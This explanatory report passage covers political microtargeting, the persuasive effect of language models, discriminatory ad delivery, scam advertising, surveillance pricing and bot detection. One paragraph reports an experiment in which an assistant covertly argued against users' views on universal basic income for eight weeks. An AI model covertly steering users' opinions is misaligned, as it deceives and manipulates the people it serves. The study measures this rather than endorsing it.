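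SCL's marketing material promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that Nix also promoted the company's supposed success at changing votes by exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities. The regulator's investigators examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and concluded that the 5,000 figure was probably an exaggeration. One list of SCL's datasets from 2015 included about 50 data points per person from voter files on 160 million people, and only 10 psychological data points per person on 30 million.

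The ICO found that SCL had relied mostly on standard, freely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data they were trained on but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees privately doubted the models and worried about what the company was telling the public. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine. The regulator also referred SCL's conduct to Britain's Insolvency Service, and Nix received a seven-year ban from acting as a company director, though the ban doesn't show whether the company's methods worked.

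Accounts of the affair often include the Brexit referendum. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* states that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the Vote Leave campaign, and *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* gives a similar account based on press interviews with Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the company. The regulator instead found that SCL had done only limited work, on membership data from the UK Independence Party, and that the data Kogan had supplied to it covered American voters and were no use in Britain. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, which worked for Vote Leave and had close ties to SCL.

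The regulator suspected that American campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data, if any, had gone into a particular campaign. You couldn't tell the advertisements' effect even from a complete record of them, because nobody randomly withheld them from some voters for comparison. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in general elections was zero. None of this rules out that Cambridge Analytica had an effect in a close race. The people whose data was collected lost privacy whether or not the advertisements worked.

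### What personalisation adds to a language model's message

Language models can write a different message for every voter, which no campaign could previously afford. To measure the effect of personalisation itself, researchers have to compare the same model with and without information about the person. Comparisons with human persuaders can be misleading. For example, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 has outperformed human debaters when it knew its opponents' demographic details, but that result combines the effect of the details with GPT-4's own persuasive ability.

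The largest direct test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. For some participants, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. They also trained some models on this kind of information and on details such as age and party. The table shows how much personalisation and other changes added to the models' persuasive effect.

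| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

With a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by 8.34 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth to that effect. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Instructing the models to use facts helped much more, although the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Information also seems to explain why AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters,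 but its advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

The figure for personalisation may be small partly because the format was a conversation. People state their own objections and the model answers them, so even the version without a profile is somewhat tailored. A profile might add more to an advertisement, which can't respond. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, across studies with 1,788 participants. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political advertisements matched to personality kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned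 people about the targeting.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two donation experiments. Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people advice about a fictional situation from assistants that differed in warmth and in whether they referred to the person's interests and background. The assistant with a neutral tone and no personal references persuaded people most.

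In both donation experiments, messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst, which matters because profiles are often wrong. If a profile is right 60% of the time, as with the personality predictions above, and a correct match gains as much as a wrong match loses, the average gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of what a perfect profile would achieve. Experiments that ask participants about their personalities directly avoid most of these errors, so they probably overstate what a company could achieve with inferred traits.

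### From paid experiments to ordinary life

Nearly all of these studies measure opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers didn't test personalisation, so its effect on actions could be larger or smaller than its effect on opinions.

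Participants in these studies are also paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural setting with 3,160 American voters. Participants first used a general-purpose assistant for four weeks, and those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences. Over the next eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

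This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved them by 0.36. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added prompts about economic news. The experiment shows that a personalised assistant had little influence when it had to be subtle, even though its users had come to trust it. It can't show what personalisation added, because all the groups had the same personalised assistant.

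Profiles may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for choosing what to say. In the petition experiments, the conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and Facebook likes predicted political allegiance fairly well. A campaign could therefore gain a lot by finding its supporters and sending them all the same message. In 2017, Matz and her co-authors gave the more worrying example of an online casino that targets people with traits linked to problem gambling. The casino could profit from finding these people even if it didn't tailor its advertisement to them.

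## How does profiling lead to discrimination, fraud and unfair prices?

Much of the commercial value of profiling comes from letting companies choose who sees an offer and sometimes what price they see. A casino that can identify likely problem gamblers, for example, doesn't need a persuasive advertisement. Choosing people this way can harm them even when the offers are ordinary. They may never see a job they would have wanted, see one scam after another, or pay more than other customers for the same thing.

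### How an auction can exclude people

When a space for an advertisement opens in someone's Facebook feed, Meta holds an auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank the competitors:

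total value = bid × predicted response + quality score

The predicted response is the chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the advertisement's text and images are. Most advertisers just set a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job advertisement, leaving quality scores aside. The software predicts that 2% of views in group 1 and 1% of views in group 2 will lead to a click. A view is worth $1 × 0.02 = $0.02 in group 1 and $0.01 in group 2. If a rival advertisement is worth $0.015 per view in both groups, the job advertisement wins every view in group 1 and none in group 2. The employer didn't ask to exclude anyone, and the software doesn't need data on who belongs to which group. Real auctions have many rivals with different values, so the result is usually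 a skew rather than total exclusion.

The same thing can happen when both groups are equally interested. If everyone clicks 2% of the time but a cosmetics company values each view by group 2 at $0.025, the job advertisement loses all of group 2 because other advertisers have made those people expensive to reach.

### Evidence of skewed delivery

Some advertisers discriminate intentionally by choosing whom to leave out. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), ProPublica showed in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", and later showed that some firms limited job advertisements to people under a certain age. Skewed ad delivery arises afterwards, when the platform chooses which members of the advertiser's audience will see the advertisement.

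In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to isolate the platform's part in this. They bought Facebook advertisements with identical targeting and compared who saw them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. The researchers also made some images almost transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's software must have been using the image itself to predict who would respond, not just reacting to users' clicks.

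In the same year, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a test, run in 191 countries, of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click, so predicted interest can't easily explain the gap. The researchers attributed the gap to price, since other advertisers pay more to reach women.

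Differences in qualifications could explain why men and women see different job ads, so in 2021 Basileal Imana and two co-authors compared ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook's ad delivery showed a significant gender skew and LinkedIn's did not. This is the best evidence that a large advertising business can avoid at least some of the skew, although the two sites have different users.

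An advertiser's choice of objective can also affect who sees its ads. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a US state agency that advertised help for new businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency's marketing contractor ran two campaigns for 31 weeks with the same wording, keywords and budget. One was set to maximise clicks, and the other to maximise useful actions on the agency's website after the click. Among users with a Google gender label, those labelled male accounted for 55% of views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. If men had simply searched for business terms more often, both campaigns should have leaned towards men. Men were more likely to click and women were slightly more likely to use the site afterwards, which fits the difference between the campaigns, but Google doesn't disclose enough to confirm the cause.

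None of these audits tracked who missed a job or a home because of the unequal access, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

### The settlement that changed Meta's auction

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the suit alleged that Meta let advertisers target by traits that fair-housing law protects, and that its lookalike tool and ad-delivery software relied partly on such traits. The parties settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta admitted no wrongdoing, stopped using the lookalike tool for housing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law. Meta also had to build software to reduce skew by sex and race in ad delivery, a much more expensive requirement.

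Removing protected traits from the data wouldn't have been enough to prevent discrimination, because browsing history and group memberships can stand in for those traits. Dent (2025) explains this in *Profiling by Proxy*, a report for the British campaign Open Rights Group. Meta accepts that ad delivery can differ between groups even when advertisers don't target by sex, age or postcode, because people's interests and activity differ.

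Meta's Variance Reduction System, which started with housing advertisements in January 2023, corrects the results instead. It compares each group's share of views of a housing advertisement with the group's share of all advertisement views among the eligible audience in the past 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women should each get 50% of the views but actually get 60% and 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that 10% of the views would have to move from one group to the other. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to close the gap. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

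The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of 10% or less. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and an earlier review by the same consultancy found that Meta had met them. These are the results for advertisements with more than 1,000 views:

| Variance measured by | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
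| Estimated race or ethnicity | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the government's consent, and supplied the aggregated data that Guidehouse checked. In an independent test, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of advertisements for things like hair products, golf and college courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the correct shares by averaging the results with the system on, which biases the comparison in the system's favour, but the shift was large and consistent.

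Switching the system on also cut the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person by 12%. The earlier job advertisement shows why. Raising its bid for group 2 by more than half would win those views. If the winner pays what the view was worth to the rival, each view costs $0.015 in either group, but a click costs $0.75 in group 1 and $1.50 in group 2, and the budget runs out sooner. Cutting the bid for group 1 by more than a quarter would also make the groups equal, but then neither group would see the advertisement. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less.

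The targets have other weaknesses. They count views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also count every advertisement equally, and the race target lets Meta leave out 19% of them. In a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exploited this.

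Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't require. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one advertisement this way, three times for each label, but the result suggests that Meta did less where no court was checking.

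They also tried giving each group its own budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting the budget still cost more than an ordinary campaign. Housing advertisers can't easily split budgets this way, because in the United States platforms bar them from targeting by sex or race. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) suggests asking users which opportunities they want to see instead of relying on the platform's guess.

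Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Corpus and Koenecke, in a paper published just before that date, describe the system as operating. But the latest review on the government's case page covers August 2024, and the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from January 2025. Public records don't show how well the system has worked since those dates, or whether Meta kept it after oversight was due to end.

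### Finding people at a weak moment

The auction can also show people too many advertisements of a particular kind. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document, prepared by Facebook staff for a large bank, that described how the company could tell from posts and photos when young people, some of them still at school, felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of "a confidence boost". Facebook replied that it had no tool for targeting people by emotional state and that the analysis, which used anonymous and aggregated data, had never been used for advertising. In 2025 a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, told the US Senate that the company had let advertisers reach teenage girls who had just deleted selfies. Meta called her testimony false. The document is good evidence that staff promoted such inferences to a client, but not that anyone used them to buy advertisements.

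The evidence on gambling is more concrete. In 2021 *The New York Times* described the records that the British betting company Sky Bet and its data suppliers held on a man with a serious gambling problem. After he stopped gambling, the company's software labelled him a customer to "win back" and estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he returned. He received emails promoting slot machines. This shows that the company wanted him to gamble again, but not that it intended to exploit an addiction. In 2024 Britain's data regulator reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for sharing visitors' data with advertising firms before they could consent, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately misused data to target vulnerable gamblers.

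A profiling system can single out addicted people even if nobody designed it to. A House of Lords committee estimated in 2020 that British gambling companies made 60% of their profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. A system trained to find the customers who will spend the most will tend to find those people, because heavy spending and addiction overlap. The operator may not foresee this at first, but it can find out by checking its customer records.

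Profiling has since become faster. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, a statement by the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, argues that advertising systems can now infer what influences a young person, write a message to match and learn from the response. The experiments on personalised persuasion give some reason to doubt how much this tailoring adds to a message's effect. EU law already restricts profiling-based advertising to minors.

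### Why clicking on one scam brings more

The most detailed evidence of harm from personalised advertising comes from internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters, whose prize-winning reports from late 2025 are reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In December 2024 Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, or four or five for each daily user. These brought in about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate, which included advertisements for illegal gambling and other banned goods, was $16 billion, or about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

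According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. This is because a click on a fake investment offer raises the predicted response to similar offers, which then win more auctions to show that person an ad. The reports give no figure for how many extra scam advertisements people see.

Meta's rules left many suspected fraudsters in business. It banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If those predictions are accurate, then of 1,000 advertisers scored at 90%, about 900 are fraudsters, and all of them stay. Some caution is reasonable because a ban can ruin an honest business, but a 95% threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Meta also didn't block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least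 eight times, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing access.

If a suspected scammer fell below the threshold, Meta charged it more to win auctions. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests of these "penalty bids" had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But the policy may protect the most susceptible people least. Suppose Meta counts only half of a suspected scammer's $1 bid. For a typical user with a 2% chance of clicking, the advertisement's value falls from $0.02 to $0.01, and it loses to a rival worth $0.015. For someone with a 5% chance, it falls from $0.05 to $0.025 and still wins.

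For Meta, the scammers' fraud is a side effect, but the documents show that managers knew of it and weighed the cost of reducing it. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Another document compared possible fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk.

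The clearest evidence of what Meta could do about scam advertisements comes from China, whose advertisers supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of this revenue from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. According to a document, the team was then "asked to pause" after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, intervened. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. These figures don't come from a controlled experiment, but the fall and rebound strongly suggest that Meta was not already doing all it could.

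Stone said that the documents give "a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was a revenue projection rather than a hard limit, that the China team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

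### Prices set from personal data

A company that can predict how likely someone is to buy can also try to predict how much they would pay. Critics call the use of personal data to set individual prices surveillance pricing. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from documents they had demanded from pricing consultants and software firms. The firms had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops, and their tools could use location, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information. In one, a shopper profiled as a new parent might see more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the results. The findings describe what the tools can do but don't measure how many people pay more because of them.

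Sellers can charge people different prices without profiling them. An A/B test of prices decides at random who pays more, whereas profile-based pricing charges the same kinds of people more each time. To tell the two apart, investigators need shoppers whose traits they know, so they can check whether those traits predict the price.

The best-known grocery test found price differences but no evidence of profiling. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, had 437 volunteers look up the same products from the same shops on the delivery app Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them later that month. Random tests can still help a company set profile-based prices later, because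 a record of who bought at the higher price is the data a model would need for training.

In a 2014 study, Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared results for 300 real users and many test accounts on 16 shopping and travel sites, and found that nine sites varied prices or the order of products between users. Expedia appeared to assign visitors at random to different orderings of hotels, while Orbitz offered lower prices on some hotels to people who had logged in. In the same year, Thomas Vissers and colleagues checked 25 airlines with 66 artificial user profiles and found no systematic price discrimination. Both studies are more than a decade old. In 2025 Delta Air Lines said it planned to set 20% of its domestic fares with AI by the end of the year, then told US senators that it didn't use personal data to set individual prices.

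A company's pricing can discriminate without anyone intending it. In 2015 ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's postcode, and that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company said its prices reflected regional costs and competition.

Profile-based prices don't always hurt customers overall. Suppose a product costs $3 to supply, 100 people would pay up to $10 and another 100 would pay up to $6. With a single price, the seller makes a profit of $700 at $10 and $600 at $6, so it charges $10 and half the people go without. If it can tell the groups apart, the second group can buy at $6 and nobody pays more. But if the second group has 150 people, a single price of $6 makes a profit of $750 and everyone buys. A seller that could identify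 the first group would then charge each of them $4 more. In experiments with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found that personalised prices would have raised its profits by 19% compared with the best single price and reduced customers' total benefit, although more than 60% of customers would have paid less.

New York was the first state to require companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data. Since November 2025, the notice has had to appear beside the price, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Customers can't learn from the notice whether they are paying more or less than others. Bills in California and Colorado would have banned surveillance pricing instead, and in 2026 Maryland's legislature considered a ban for large grocery shops, which Governor Wes Moore supported.

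### Who gains from behavioural advertising?

The industry argues that everyone gains from profiling, because users see relevant advertisements and get free services, small sellers find customers they couldn't afford to reach through television, and publishers earn more. Some evidence supports this. Using experiments on Facebook and Instagram, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that losing data from other sites and apps would raise advertisers' typical cost of winning a customer by about a third. Small advertisers seemed to suffer most. Another study compared ordinary Facebook users with a group who had seen no advertisements for years. Both groups placed about the same value on Facebook, which suggests that advertisements don't bother most users much. The study didn't measure losses to scams or the harm to people who were never shown a job advertisement.

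Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti reviewed the economic research in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* and found little evidence that behavioural advertising benefits anyone except the intermediaries that handle the data. They argue that many studies of privacy rules measure short-term costs to particular businesses and miss how markets adapt. Estimates of what publishers gain vary widely. One study of American advertising exchanges found that publishers earned 52% less from users who had opted out of behavioural advertising, while another found that a tracking cookie raised a publisher's revenue by about 4%.

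Targeted advertisements may show shoppers relevant products without offering them a good deal. Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products in targeted advertisements with alternatives from an ordinary search. The advertised products tended to cost more and come from lower-quality sellers.

Limiting the data may also reduce fraud. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and most users refused. Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and colleagues compared American postcodes with different shares of iPhone users before and after the change. They estimated that a 10% higher share of iPhone users led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud. Areas with many iPhones are richer and may have changed in other ways, but the result fits what Meta's documents describe, since scammers use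 the same data as everyone else to find the people most likely to respond.

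## How do bots spread misinformation, and how many are there?

Feeds and advertising systems learn from what people appear to do, so anyone who can fake the activity of many people can influence what real users see. Automated accounts are a cheap way to do this. But journalists and researchers have probably blamed bots for more than they have done, partly because bot-detection software often mistakes humans for bots.

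### Who runs automated accounts, and why

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as any wholly or partly automated account, whatever its purpose. Many bots are harmless and don't pretend to be people. News agencies, for example, use them to post headlines, and a Dutch website uses one to announce research jobs. Social bots are the ones that pose as people, and they overlap with several other kinds of account.

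| Kind of account | Who or what posts | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bot | Software, openly | Sharing headlines, job openings or alerts |
| Spam account | Mostly software | Selling things or luring people into scams |
| Fake follower | Software, if it posts at all | Making a customer look popular |
| Social bot | Software posing as a person | Promoting a politician, a product or a share price |
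| Cyborg | Software, with a person stepping in when needed | The same, with less risk of detection |
| Paid troll | A person using a false identity | Influence operations and harassment |

Russia's Internet Research Agency relied largely on paid staff to run accounts that posed as Americans around the 2016 election. A search for automation can miss such accounts.

States run some of the largest networks. In October 2026, X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Two months earlier, X had reported a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them posted about AI data centres, the subject that news coverage focused on (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*).

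Bots also take part in domestic politics. In the 2010 US midterm elections, they supported some candidates and smeared others by posting thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, note that investigators usually can't find out who is behind such accounts.

Other operators want money. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes an account that replied to a large number of tweets with the same cryptocurrency advertisement. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about stock manipulation on social media, after researchers had described the role of bots in it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes many fake accounts as used for spam and run for financial gain.

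Some businesses sell fake followers and engagement. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that an American company, Devumi, had sold customers more than 200 million Twitter followers using at least 3.5 million automated accounts. The trade continues. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), an experiment by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, assesses platforms on how well they remove fake engagement and how much it costs to buy.

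### How fake engagement becomes reach

Bots can make a post look popular before many people have seen it. Suppose a feed estimates the appeal of a new post from its first views, and real users like the post 2% of the time. The first 200 real views bring 4 likes. If 20 bots also view and like the post, the rate becomes 24 out of 220, or 10.9%, and a feed that can't recognise the bots will treat the post as more than five times as appealing as it is. An operator who waited until the post had 20,000 real views would need 2,000 bots to get the same result.

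The boost fades if real people like the post less often than the bots did. If the feed shows the post to another 2,000 people who like it at the usual rate, the overall rate falls to 64 out of 2,220, or 2.9%, but only after those 2,000 people have seen it.

Feeds such as X's rank posts by predicted reactions rather than a simple count of likes, and platforms try to discount fake accounts. But any fake reactions they miss become training data for these predictions. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic method of coordinated fake accounts as inflating engagement so that algorithms make posts more visible.

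Operators also try to reach more people by having bots reply to or mention well-known users. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. If someone with a large following repeats such a claim, it can reach those followers even if the bot has none of its own.

A group of bots can also make an opinion look common. People reasonably give more weight to a view that many others seem to have reached independently, but a hundred accounts controlled by one operator provide no more evidence than a single account. Even if this gets a post seen, it may not change what people believe.

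A platform that rewards engagement has little incentive to look hard for fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these accounts can inflate the activity figures that drive a platform's revenue, and that users often don't leave in protest because they can't recognise sophisticated bots. The incentive has limits, since advertisers don't want to pay to reach software and a feed full of spam drives people away. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). The operators of social bots intend to deceive, whereas for the platforms the resulting harm is a side effect they have known about for years and only partly dealt with.

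Money gives people with no political aims a reason to spread misinformation. Websites have long earned advertising money from false stories. In 2023 X began paying popular users a share of its revenue, at first based on the advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. This rewarded users for provoking long arguments, whether or not their posts were true. In late 2024 X switched to counting engagement from paying subscribers, which made free fake accounts less useful for collecting money directly, though they could still help a post reach those subscribers.

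### What the classic studies measured

Most of the public's ideas about bots come from research on Twitter around the 2016 US election. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets about the election, posted by about 2.8 million accounts in September and October 2016. They ran the 50,000 most active accounts through a bot detector, which classified 7,183 as likely bots. From this they estimated that about 400,000 bots, nearly 15% of all the accounts, had written about 19% of the tweets.

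The estimate of 400,000 likely bots comes from testing only the most active 2% of accounts. Of those, 14.4% were likely bots, and 14.4% of all 2.8 million accounts is about 400,000. This assumes that an account that tweeted once about a debate was as likely to be a bot as one of the most active accounts. Since many bots post constantly, the estimate is probably too high.

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, tracked 389,569 articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing false or misleading stories, and 13.6 million tweets that linked to them between May 2016 and March 2017. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such an article, a bot detector labelled 6% as bots. The accounts labelled as bots posted 31% of the tweets. Of the 961 accounts that shared the articles most, the detector labelled 33% as bots.

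Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter, and they tended to mention users with many followers. Human users retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted one another. But 6% of 915 accounts is only about 55, so mistaking a few very active people for bots could change the 31% considerably. Bots' early sharing also doesn't prove that they made articles go viral. The analysis covered early sharing of the 1,000 most viral stories, and bots may have been quick to share articles that would have spread anyway.

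Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They included every story that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people spread these stories through about 126,000 separate chains of retweets. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

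To test whether bots caused the gap in spread between true and false stories, Vosoughi and colleagues used a detector to identify bots and measured the gap with and without them. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so people must have caused most of the gap. False stories also differed more than true ones from what the people sharing them had seen in the previous 60 days, which may be part of the reason.

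This finding and that of Shao and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that, without bots, a true story would get 1,000 retweets and a false one 1,700. If bots increase both by 30%, the totals become 1,300 and 2,210. Bots have added 510 retweets to the false story, but they don't explain its lead, because it would get 1.7 times as many retweets as the true one with or without them.

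The two teams also studied different material. Most of Shao's articles had never been fact-checked, and his team compared them with articles by fact-checkers, which are a small and unusual part of all true news. Bots amplified the misleading articles but not the fact-checks. That is compatible with bots amplifying the much wider range of true stories in Vosoughi's data as much as the false ones. Cresci and colleagues, including Shao's co-author Menczer, now call it a misconception that bots are mainly responsible for spreading disinformation, and they see no scientific consensus on how much bots matter.

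### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly humans

All three studies used Botometer, a bot detector built at Indiana University, or its predecessor BotOrNot. Vosoughi's team also repeated its test with a second detector. According to Yang and colleagues, Botometer collects an account's 200 latest tweets and other users' mentions of it, then calculates more than 1,000 features, such as the account's age, how often it posts and how many verbs it uses. It compares these features with those of accounts already labelled as bot or human, by people or other methods, and gives the account a score between 0 and 1. On its own labelled collection, Botometer has an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

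Even a good detector can produce poor results when bots are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 5% of them are bots. A detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people.

| | Accounts | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| People | 950,000 | 47,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 92,500 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 9.25% of accounts are bots, almost twice the true share. On a platform with no bots, the same detector would still flag 5% of accounts.

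A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct share of bots. But the error rates vary with the accounts being tested. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of the people in a particular debate, it will flag 12.1% of all accounts, and a researcher who still assumes a 5% false-positive rate will calculate that 8.4% of accounts are bots.

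Testing a bot detector on the dataset it was trained on doesn't show how often it will be wrong on other accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) showed that simple rules using only a few features performed almost as well as the best detectors on most standard datasets. The rules worked because of quirks in how researchers had gathered each dataset, and detectors trained on some datasets did badly on others. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the detector Botometer for three months on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. Its scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed enough over time that accounts switched between being classed as bots and as humans.

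Researchers also have to choose the score above which an account counts as a bot, and the choice can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues showed this with tweets about two cryptocurrencies and Apple shares. With a cut-off of 0.5, bots wrote a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the opposite was true.

### The dispute over Botometer

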